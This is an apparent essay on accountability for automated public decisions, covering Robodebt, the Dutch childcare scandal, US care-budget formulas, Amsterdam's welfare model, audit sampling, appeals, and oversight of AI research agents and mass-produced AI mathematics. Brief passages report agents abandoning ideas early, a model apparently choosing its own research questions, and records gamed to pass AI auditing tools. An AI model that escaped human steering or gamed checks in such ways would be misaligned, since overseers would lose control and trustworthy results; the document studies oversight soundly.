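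Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then claimed benefits for the remaining 16 while she had no other income, and declared everything correctly. Her employer reports A$20,000 for the year, which averages A$769 a fortnight over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of about A$310 a fortnight, or A$4,950 in total, and may add a 10% penalty, even though she owes nothing.

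Two different figures for Robodebt round to A$1.7 billion, the amount press accounts often give as the size of the scheme. The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, puts the debts at an estimated A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The state pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The 866,857 cases in the original proposal were possible overpayments in the records, not people who owed money.

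Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year, and asked recipients and employers for information before raising a debt. The new scheme removed most of this work. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The Royal Commission, quoted by AIhub (2023), found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

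The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. People had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed. Some people who received letters confirmed their annual income without realising that the system would average it and use it against them. According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, mothers testified that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

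The first warnings came in late 2014, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document saying that the plan would need new legislation. Less than two weeks later, the proposal being prepared for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and falsely claimed that officials would assess income the same way as before. The Royal Commission found that senior public servants had misled Cabinet, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme*.

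Recipients, community groups and other public servants warned of problems once the letters went out. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the first tier of the administrative tribunal rejected averaging in numerous rulings. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not routinely publish such decisions. The department did not appeal, so no higher tribunal gave a public ruling that would have exposed the problem. The ombudsman and other watchdogs did not stop the scheme either. In November 2019, facing a case in the Federal Court, the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone.

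The state eventually took financial responsibility for Robodebt. It cancelled the debts in 2020, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in parliament, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The New Daily (2023) puts the class action settlement at A$1.2 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

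Individual officials took longer to answer for their conduct. The Royal Commission's report included a sealed chapter recommending civil or criminal proceedings against some people. Holmes referred parts of the report to four bodies, including the federal police and the anti-corruption commission, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023). In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

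Robodebt used no machine learning. The Royal Commission called it "a system of business rules", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Anyone who knew the averaging rule could see why it produced false debts, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. The scheme failed the tracking condition because the averaged figure was the same whether or not the student had worked in a particular fortnight. Tracing was much easier, since named people had received advice about the rule and gone ahead.

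### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The officials who checked an application did not learn why the model had flagged it.

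The system wrongly accused families mainly in the years before 2021. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that it wrongly accused about 35,000 families in 2021, but that is the year the government fell. Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 35,000 victims. The accusations came from officials as well as the model. Officials decided to stop payments and reclaim money, and many investigations began with suspicions about a childminding agency, whose customers they then treated as suspects.

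A strict reading of the law made these decisions ruinous. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and those who could not document the full payment could lose the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 but lacked proof of a €200 payment might have to return all of it. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019.

The authority had received clear warnings by then. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families, and one of the authority's senior lawyers advised it internally to compensate parents it had wronged. Managers did not follow the advice. Parents' lawyers, two members of parliament and journalists kept pressing for answers, and in December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the authority, ministers, legislators and the courts had all played a part in violating basic principles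 of the rule of law.

Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month, but he returned as prime minister after an election. The state offered victims at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, so the money went from one part of the state to another.

More than 2,000 children from families affected by the scandal went into care, but it is not clear that the scandal was the cause. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. This does not rule out that debt contributed in particular families.

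### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for care that lets disabled people live at home. In 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of care each person needed. Nurses still carried out the assessments, but software used the answers to place people in groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

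Legal aid lawyers warned about the system and challenged it on behalf of several people. The case revealed coding errors, including one that affected people with cerebral palsy. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the system because the agency had not properly notified the public before adopting it. According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, not even the system's creators could fully explain it, so software can be opaque even without machine learning.

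Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When people asked why their budgets had fallen, the state called the formula a trade secret. They sued in 2012 and discovered that officials had discarded most of the records meant for developing the formula because the data were so poor. In 2016 a federal court held that the state's method violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures.

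*Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. A court agreed that the cut violated due process because the vendor disclosed neither the factors it used nor a reason specific to her.

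These lawsuits forced agencies to change their methods but did not determine which officials should have prevented the harm. The people affected had to find lawyers and wait years for an answer while receiving less care.

### What the software changed

| | Robodebt | Netherlands | Arkansas | Idaho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of software | Fixed rules | Self-learning model | Fixed rules | Fixed formula based on past data |
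| Role of people | Largely absent from the online phase | Checked flagged applications and reclaimed money | Assessed needs but did not set hours | Assessed needs but did not calculate budgets |
| What people had to show | Their earnings years earlier | Full proof of childcare payments | That they needed more hours than their group received | That a secret formula was wrong |
| What brought change | Federal Court case | Public pressure and a parliamentary inquiry | State court ruling | Federal court ruling |

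A ban on machine learning would have affected only the Dutch system. Requiring a human in the loop would have done little there, because officials were already making the decisions. In both Australia and the Netherlands, much of the harm came from making people disprove debts and ignoring those who said the method was wrong. Officials can do both without software. In 2015, Australia ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff relied on the same tax data to raise debts against people who did not reply.

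Automation still made Robodebt much worse. It sent more letters in a week than the old system had completed reviews in a year, and it removed staff who might have noticed that a student had worked for only part of the year. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission called this removal of people "a key factor in the harm it did". An agency that plans to automate debt recovery should therefore keep the burden of proof on itself and make sure complaints reach someone who can stop the system.

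Terry Carney, a legal scholar who ruled against averaging as a tribunal member, doubts that better procedures are enough. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that recent reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of harm. Holmes made a related point when she criticised politicians for portraying welfare recipients as a burden on taxpayers. If ministers want savings badly enough, officials may be reluctant to tell them a scheme is unlawful.

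### Assigning responsibility before deployment

An agency can make both the gap and the crumple zone less likely by assigning responsibility before it switches a system on. It should publish a short record that answers five questions:

1. Who chose the objective?
2. Who approved the system?
3. Who can stop it?
4. Who must explain its decisions?
5. Who pays for errors?

The first four answers should name the holder of a specific post, because "the department" cannot resign or give evidence to an inquiry. The fifth should name a budget as well. Each person needs enough power and information for the role. Someone responsible for explaining decisions, for example, needs access to the vendor's formula, so the agency must secure that access in the contract. The person who approves the system should record which tests and legal advice she has read, and acknowledge that she is answerable for the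 results. When she leaves, her successor should review and sign the record, but the original approver should remain answerable for her own decision.

A caseworker who only reviews individual cases should not be responsible for the design of the system. She also cannot be responsible for correcting its decisions if she lacks the power to change them. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), reviewers of a newer Australian system can only order another assessment, after which the software decides again.

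If Australia had used this method in 2015, the record for Robodebt might have looked like this:

| Responsibility | Who would have held it | What they would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | Minister for Social Services | State whether the aim was to correct overpayments or reach a savings target |
| Approving the system | Secretary (chief official) of the Department of Human Services | Certify that averaging was lawful and attach the 2014 advice |
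| Stopping it | The same secretary, with a duty to act on set warning signs | Suspend new debts if many people did not reply or tribunals rejected the method |
| Explaining decisions | Head of the compliance division | Provide a phone line and show the evidence for each fortnight |
| Paying for errors | Secretary, from the department's own budget | Refund wrongful debts with interest and compensate for further harm |

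The approval would probably have made the biggest difference. With the lawyers' advice attached, the secretary could not have told Cabinet that the plan raised no legal problem. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends a similar safeguard, under which new policy proposals would include a statement of whether they need a change in the law, along with any legal advice on that question.

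The duty to stop the system could have applied before the online launch. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to average the incomes of many people who had never seen its letter. A rule requiring staff to obtain payslips or bank records before raising a debt against anyone who had not replied would have prevented much of the harm. It would also have removed much of the expected saving, and the minister would then have had to defend that openly.

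The record would not have stopped officials who were willing to lie. Holmes found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and people who would mislead Cabinet might also sign a false certificate. With a signature, investigators would at least have known whom to question first. Having an outside body check the certificate before the first letter went out would have helped more. The Royal Commission also recommended letting the Public Service Commissioner investigate former agency heads, so that they could still be held accountable after leaving the job.

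Officials who fear personal blame may reject systems that would help people. The agency can reduce this fear by protecting anyone who honestly disclosed the known risks and acted promptly on warnings, but it should not protect the department's budget. If the national treasury paid for every wrongful debt while the department kept credit for the savings, the department would have little financial reason to find its mistakes.

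## Approving, auditing and appealing automated decisions

A signed approval shows whom to question if a system fails, but the official may have signed without good evidence that the system would work. Green argues that governments should therefore move from human oversight to institutional oversight, in which public bodies decide whether an agency may use a system, then keep checking it.

Green thinks that individual review gives false reassurance. Reviewers often miss mistakes, yet their presence makes a doubtful system look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but called it only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the detectives' sloppy work, although he himself admitted that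 the system was wrong 96% of the time. More careful detectives might have prevented that arrest, but Green thinks no amount of care could justify using such a system.

### Two stages before launch

In Green's first stage, the agency writes a justification for using the algorithm. It must first check that the use does not cross a red line, such as a ban on facial recognition by police. It then considers how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted:

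| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

If people will make decisions with the help of an algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green proposes testing it in a laboratory, first with lay people, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who will use the algorithm. He would presume that human oversight fails until the agency proves otherwise. When he wrote, he had found no policy that required such tests before launch.

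In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and waits for public approval. For local governments, Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology. National agencies could consult the public the way US agencies must when they make regulations.

Amsterdam came close to following both stages with Smart Check, a model for finding welfare applications that might be mistaken or fraudulent. The model scored each application on 15 pieces of information, and an investigator looked into those above a threshold. Choosing whom to investigate is mainly prediction, so it needs less discretion than stopping someone's benefit. It was harder to determine whether the city could trust the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city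 trained it on past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although staff normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The city first ran the model on recent applications without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens. Engineers adjusted the weights in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared. But in a live pilot in 2023, the adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

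Green's first stage would also have required testing the investigators. The city could have given them identical files with and without a flag, to see whether the flag made them find fault with sound applications.

At the end of 2021 the developers also presented the model to the Participatieraad, an advisory council of citizens and interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, according to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam. It objected to treating age as a sign of fraud, and thought the city was processing too much personal data to catch a few irregularities. The developers removed some variables and went ahead with the pilot. After the pilot an outside researcher, Hans de Zwart, also recommended stopping. The alderman in charge agreed in November 2023, and the city council backed him in April 2024.

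Amsterdam let the model affect real applicants before the council's final vote, which Green's scheme would not allow. But a council that voted before the pilot would not have known that the bias had reversed. It would be better to vote twice, first on a short pilot with safeguards and then on permanent use.

### Four objections to public approval

Approval takes time, and delay can hurt people when existing decisions are bad. Amsterdam's human process was also biased, wrongly investigating women more often than men. Green would limit the procedure to high-stakes uses. One evaluation can also cover thousands of decisions, so a few months of testing may add little work per case. If the current system is causing serious harm, the legislature could approve a temporary replacement while testing continues.

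Another objection is that ordinary citizens lack the expertise to judge a model. The Participatieraad's members needed no statistics to ask whether catching a few irregularities was worth the intrusion, but nobody could have foreseen the reversed bias without running the model. Experts should therefore establish how a system behaves, and citizens or their representatives should decide whether that is acceptable. In Amsterdam this division was harder than it sounds, because the answer to "is it biased?" depended on the measure. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model:

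| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. When groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible but political, and a council should know that it is making it.

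Capture is a more serious problem. The agency that wants the system writes the justification, often with the vendor's data, and may pay the auditor. The Futurium forum post *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* compares the AI assurance market to credit ratings before 2008, when rated companies paid for their own ratings. A legislature can reduce the risk by choosing the auditor itself, paying from a separate budget and publishing the full report, though auditors who hope to work for vendors later may still be lenient.

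Participation can also be weak. Amsterdam did not follow the Participatieraad's advice to stop, and that body no longer exists. A citizens' assembly chosen by lot would include people who never attend consultations, but it too would only advise unless the law required the government to respond. A vote by elected councillors has more force, but welfare claimants are a minority, and a majority may approve a system it will never face. Katyal would apply to AI an American theory that courts should intervene when the political process fails to protect minorities. On that view, judges should be able to review a system for discrimination even if the council has approved it.

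### Registers and impact assessments

People can't object to a system they don't know about, so several governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. The UK's register had 125 records by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Government departments met a target to publish every tool within the register's scope that they had identified by March 2025. But the target left out their associated public bodies, and the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions, such as when disclosure would harm law enforcement or help people game the system. ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* reports that many high-risk systems known to civil society groups are still missing from the register.

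Australia asks each agency to publish its own AI transparency statement. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, looked for these statements six months after they became mandatory for many federal bodies. They found 110, but none for another 30 bodies that the requirement may have covered. Nineteen statements merely repeated or paraphrased the official standard, and 14 did not mention human oversight. The policy has no penalty for agencies that ignore it. RIMPA (2026) reports that a separate review of 23 agencies found that only 17% clearly disclosed automated decision-making. A statutory duty to describe such decisions in privacy policies begins on 10 December 2026 and may work better.

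Even a complete register can mislead readers. Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages and cited the city's bias analysis, but someone who read it during the pilot could not have learned from it that the bias had reversed. Entries should therefore include results from live use and the date of the last audit.

Impact assessments, such as Canada's questionnaire, can expose problems before a system is launched. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* argues that Rotterdam could have found the bias in its welfare fraud model by examining the categories it used. The bias fell hardest on migrant mothers in deprived areas. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test for such bias. But there is little published evidence on how often assessments have led agencies to abandon a system. Assessments also need updating.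 *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework* credits Canada with keeping its rules on automated decisions current and says that New Zealand has let its guidance fall behind.

An expiry date, or sunset clause, lets reviewers judge a system on evidence from actual use, but giving every system one would create more work than they could handle. If all 3,611 AI uses in the US federal inventory expired every three years, reviewers would have to assess about 1,200 a year. Limiting the clause to the 445 high-impact uses would reduce that to about 150. A legislative committee could hold hearings on the most contentious of these. Amsterdam's councillors, for example, asked for an extra session on how Smart Check worked. The committee should receive the audit well before the expiry date, or members will be tempted to renew a system because payments depend on it.

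### How many decisions should an auditor check?

Suppose an auditor draws 300 cases at random from the 100,000 that a benefits office decides each year. Experienced caseworkers decide each one again without seeing the software's answer, and find no serious errors. If 1% of all the decisions had serious errors, the chance of drawing 300 cases without one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of serious errors is below about 1%.

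If an auditor finds no serious errors in a random sample, dividing three by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence. A sample of 300 puts that limit at about 1%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. In a system that makes 100,000 decisions a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 1,000 serious errors. A single error among the 300 cases would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

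These figures assume that the auditor draws the sample from a complete log and that the caseworkers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only 80%, finding none in 300 cases supports an upper limit of about 1.2%. The auditor also has to start again after any update that could change the decisions.

A random sample can easily miss harm to a small group. Imagine that 500 of the 100,000 claimants are foster carers, and that the software wrongly refuses 40% of them because it misreads their allowances. Those 200 wrongful refusals would be only 0.2% of all decisions, and a random sample of 300 decisions would include no wrongful refusals about 55% of the time. If the auditor instead drew 30 cases from the foster carers, about 12 would be wrongful refusals.

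The auditor has to know which groups to check, and testing for nationality and sex separately may miss a problem that affects migrant mothers. Fixing one group's problem can also worsen another's. When Amsterdam adjusted its model to treat nationalities more equally, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Complaints, appeals and frontline staff can suggest groups to sample, and the auditor should also take a random sample.

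Outside auditors may not be able to see personal files. Amsterdam dealt with this by running Lighthouse Reports' tests on its own computers and sending the journalists totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. A public auditor with a legal right to inspect the files would not have to trust the city's figures.

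### What a usable appeal needs

An audit can show that 1% of decisions are wrong without helping anyone in that 1%. A claimant who has lost her benefit needs:

- **notice** that software took part in the decision, with enough time to appeal before the payments stop;
- **reasons** specific enough for her to spot a mistake, such as "you earned £900 in March" instead of "your risk score was high";
- **access to the data** about her and to the rule or method that turned them into a result;
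- **a decision-maker** who can look at the evidence afresh and reverse the outcome;
- **correction of similar cases**, so that one successful appeal leads the office to find everyone with the same error.

Agencies often neglect the last of these. If a foster carer wins her appeal, the office should look for the other 199 and pay them without waiting for each to complain. Otherwise only the people with the most time and confidence get their money back.

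Two American courts reached different results when people challenged scores calculated by secret methods. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The trial judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of a secret method, that its use denied him an individual sentence, and that it took his gender into account.

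In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's appeal because the judge had other reasons for the sentence and the COMPAS risk score had not been decisive. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS within limits. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that judges must be warned that the method is proprietary, that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin, and that studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as high-risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

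Houston's school district rated teachers using software that estimated how much they had raised their pupils' test scores. For some years these estimates made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The vendor, SAS, would not reveal its formula even to the district, which never audited the scores. An expert witness for the teachers could not reproduce them, despite having much more access than a teacher would get. The district also admitted it would not promptly correct a score it knew was wrong.

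In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' due process claim go ahead. Earlier rulings entitled a teacher facing dismissal to an explanation detailed enough to let them show any error in it, and these teachers could not get one. The judge decided some of their other claims in the district's favour. The case then ended in a settlement that restricted the use of such scores and required the district to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the teachers' union, AFT.

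The main difference between the cases was how much the decision depended on the score. Some Houston teachers received letters proposing their dismissal because of low scores, whereas Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Nobody can check that claim, and people often don't notice that a score has influenced them. Green finds the Wisconsin court's reasoning circular, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence is useless, and one that does change sentences needs the scrutiny the court didn't give it. Under the ruling, agencies could also keep a formula secret by adding a few other reasons to the file. A legislature could prevent this by requiring agencies to disclose the formula whenever the person making the decision was given a score.

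### Can anyone audit an agent?

All these checks are easier when a system produces one decision at a time. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that a reviewer at the end of the chain cannot govern agentic AI, because the important choices come earlier. He imagines a city that lets one system coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets. The system sets its own intermediate goals and gradually shifts investment towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. It also sends more police to areas with more recorded crime, which leads them to record more crime there. No single decision is clearly wrong, and no official can fully explain how the system made the trade-offs. Residents complain to politicians, but the system's designers set its priorities long before.

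Santoro would set limits in advance on what a system may optimise, which data it may use and when it must hand a case to a person. Falling performance would trigger a review or a shutdown. He thinks audits and occasional approvals come too late.

Santoro's argument works well against a reviewer who sees only the final output. It is weaker against institutional oversight, because Green's first stage already takes place before launch, and an elected council could set the limits Santoro wants. A city would also need audits to find out whether the system stayed within those limits. Some of his examples are less autonomous than he suggests. For example, Allegheny County's hotline staff have overridden faulty scores.

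Auditing an agent takes more than sampling its outputs. If an agent handles a benefit claim in ten steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, nearly 10% of claims will contain a mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent. An auditor should therefore examine whole cases, from the first database search to the final letter. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) treat auditing after the fact as one of three forms of oversight for agents, alongside monitoring in real time and steering them as they work. A benefits office could let an agent gather documents freely, watch its letters to claimants as they go out, and make it stop before it reduces a payment. The auditor would then check whether it had stopped every time.

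To detect harm that builds up across many decisions, the auditor also has to compare outcomes over time. In Santoro's city, that would mean publishing each neighbourhood's share of spending every year, so that the council could see the shift and change the objective.

### Using AI to check AI

People cannot read millions of log entries, so auditors will need software too. Caputo wants overseers to use AI to search agencies' records, and also proposes that judges defer to an agency's use of AI if the agency has audited its systems against set standards. This could reward agencies for finding their own mistakes, but it makes the quality of the audit crucial, and somebody has to check any AI tool the audit relies on.

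An auditing tool may share the weaknesses of the system it checks, especially if both use the same model. If both misread foster carers' allowances, the tool will approve the wrongful refusals that result. Auditors who depend on the tool may also lose the skill to decide a claim themselves. An agency's staff could learn to write records that pass the tool's checks.

Auditors can limit this dependence by using the tool to search for mistakes and having people estimate how many it missed. Suppose the tool reads all 100,000 decisions and marks 2,000 as suspicious. Caseworkers check those, then decide a random 300 of the other 98,000 again from scratch. If they find no serious errors in the 300, the rate of serious errors among the 98,000 is probably below 1%, the same limit that 300 clean cases would support without AI. The tool may have found hundreds of mistakes that a small sample would have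 missed, but the assurance about the remaining cases still comes from the caseworkers, so the office has to keep people who can decide claims without the tool.

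## Checking and steering research done by AI

An auditor can test benefits software by having caseworkers decide old claims again. Research is harder to audit this way, because nobody yet knows the answer to a new question. People have to steer the work while under way, or check the result by a method that doesn't depend on the AI system that produced it.

### One project from question to publication

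In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out two whole research projects. Each project took on the central question of a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and time on rented processors. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

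One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The agent planned to compare three methods and set aside 42 hours for exploration, but it settled on the first method after five hours. When its planned main finding failed an early test, it turned to a negative result. AI reviewers criticised its drafts, and it responded mainly by adding caveats.

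A person could have changed the outcome at four points:

| Point | What happened | What a person can decide there |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The original authors set it without hinting at an approach | Whether it is worth asking, and what would count as an answer |
| Approving experiments | The agent dropped ideas after small, weak tests | Whether to demand a larger test before giving up an idea |
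| Checking results | The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance | Whether to revise, start again or stop |
| Deciding on release | The authors rejected the paper | Whether to publish, and with what warnings |

The authors gave this paper 2 out of 6 and the other project's paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, so both papers would have passed a check for honest reporting. The agents' worst mistakes were in choosing what to test and when to give up, and a supervisor could have caught these on the first day.

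Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures, but both companies have since released stronger models.

### The verification gap

AI can now produce results faster than people can check them, a problem known as the verification gap. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes an automated system called FARS that ran for more than 417 hours from 12 February 2026 and wrote over 166 papers, or about one every two and a half hours. If AI systems in a field produced 100 findings a week and its experts could check 20, the backlog would grow by 80 a week, or by 60 if the number of experts doubled.

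Checking takes longer when researchers do not release what a checker needs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems, most of them built on language models. Code had been released for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. Only 38% had any reported method for checking that their results were new. This last figure is approximate, because a second person who classified the same systems agreed with the first less often about novelty than about what had been released.

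The gap also varies by field. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas are becoming almost free while physical tests stay slow and expensive. An agent can propose a new drug in minutes, but clinical trials still take years and require willing patients. The researchers expect the fastest progress in fields where computers can check the results.

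### What a proof checker can establish

Mathematics is the clearest example of such a field. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof in small steps. A program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones and from accepted axioms. If every step passes, the proof is valid, even if it is too long for anyone to read.

Lean does not check whether the formal theorem matches the original problem. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version accidentally covers only numbers that are both even and odd, Lean will accept a very short proof, because no such numbers exist. A person who understands the original problem has to compare the two statements and check every definition they use.

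The written explanation can also differ from the formal proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model found the solution in about 88 hours, and that formalisation and verification took another 17. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen then showed that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who studied the paper were therefore learning an argument that Lean had not checked.

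A proof checker also cannot establish that a result is new or important. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing solutions that the list's curator did not know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Finding them was useful, but someone should have searched the literature before the announcement.

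### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed some success on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI says 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases.

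Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If an expert needed 40 hours to check each manuscript, one person would need about 16 years of full-time work to check all 722.

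Within a day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The error came to light only after publication, and accounts differ on who found it. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

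About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Infobae was still reporting the 42% figure at the end of November.

The outside checks reported so far cover only a small part of the release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about results without a Lean proof.

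Poor writing slows the remaining work. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Sutherland also wants it to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help others judge what the model can and can't do.

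It is also unclear who chose the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, people had less control over the direction of this work than the release implied.

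OpenAI took a different approach on 26 October, when it announced three more results. One was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis, so this result deserves early attention. Inc. Russia reports that two of the computer scientists who developed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are coordinating the checks with Ryan Williams of MIT. At their request, OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version immediately.

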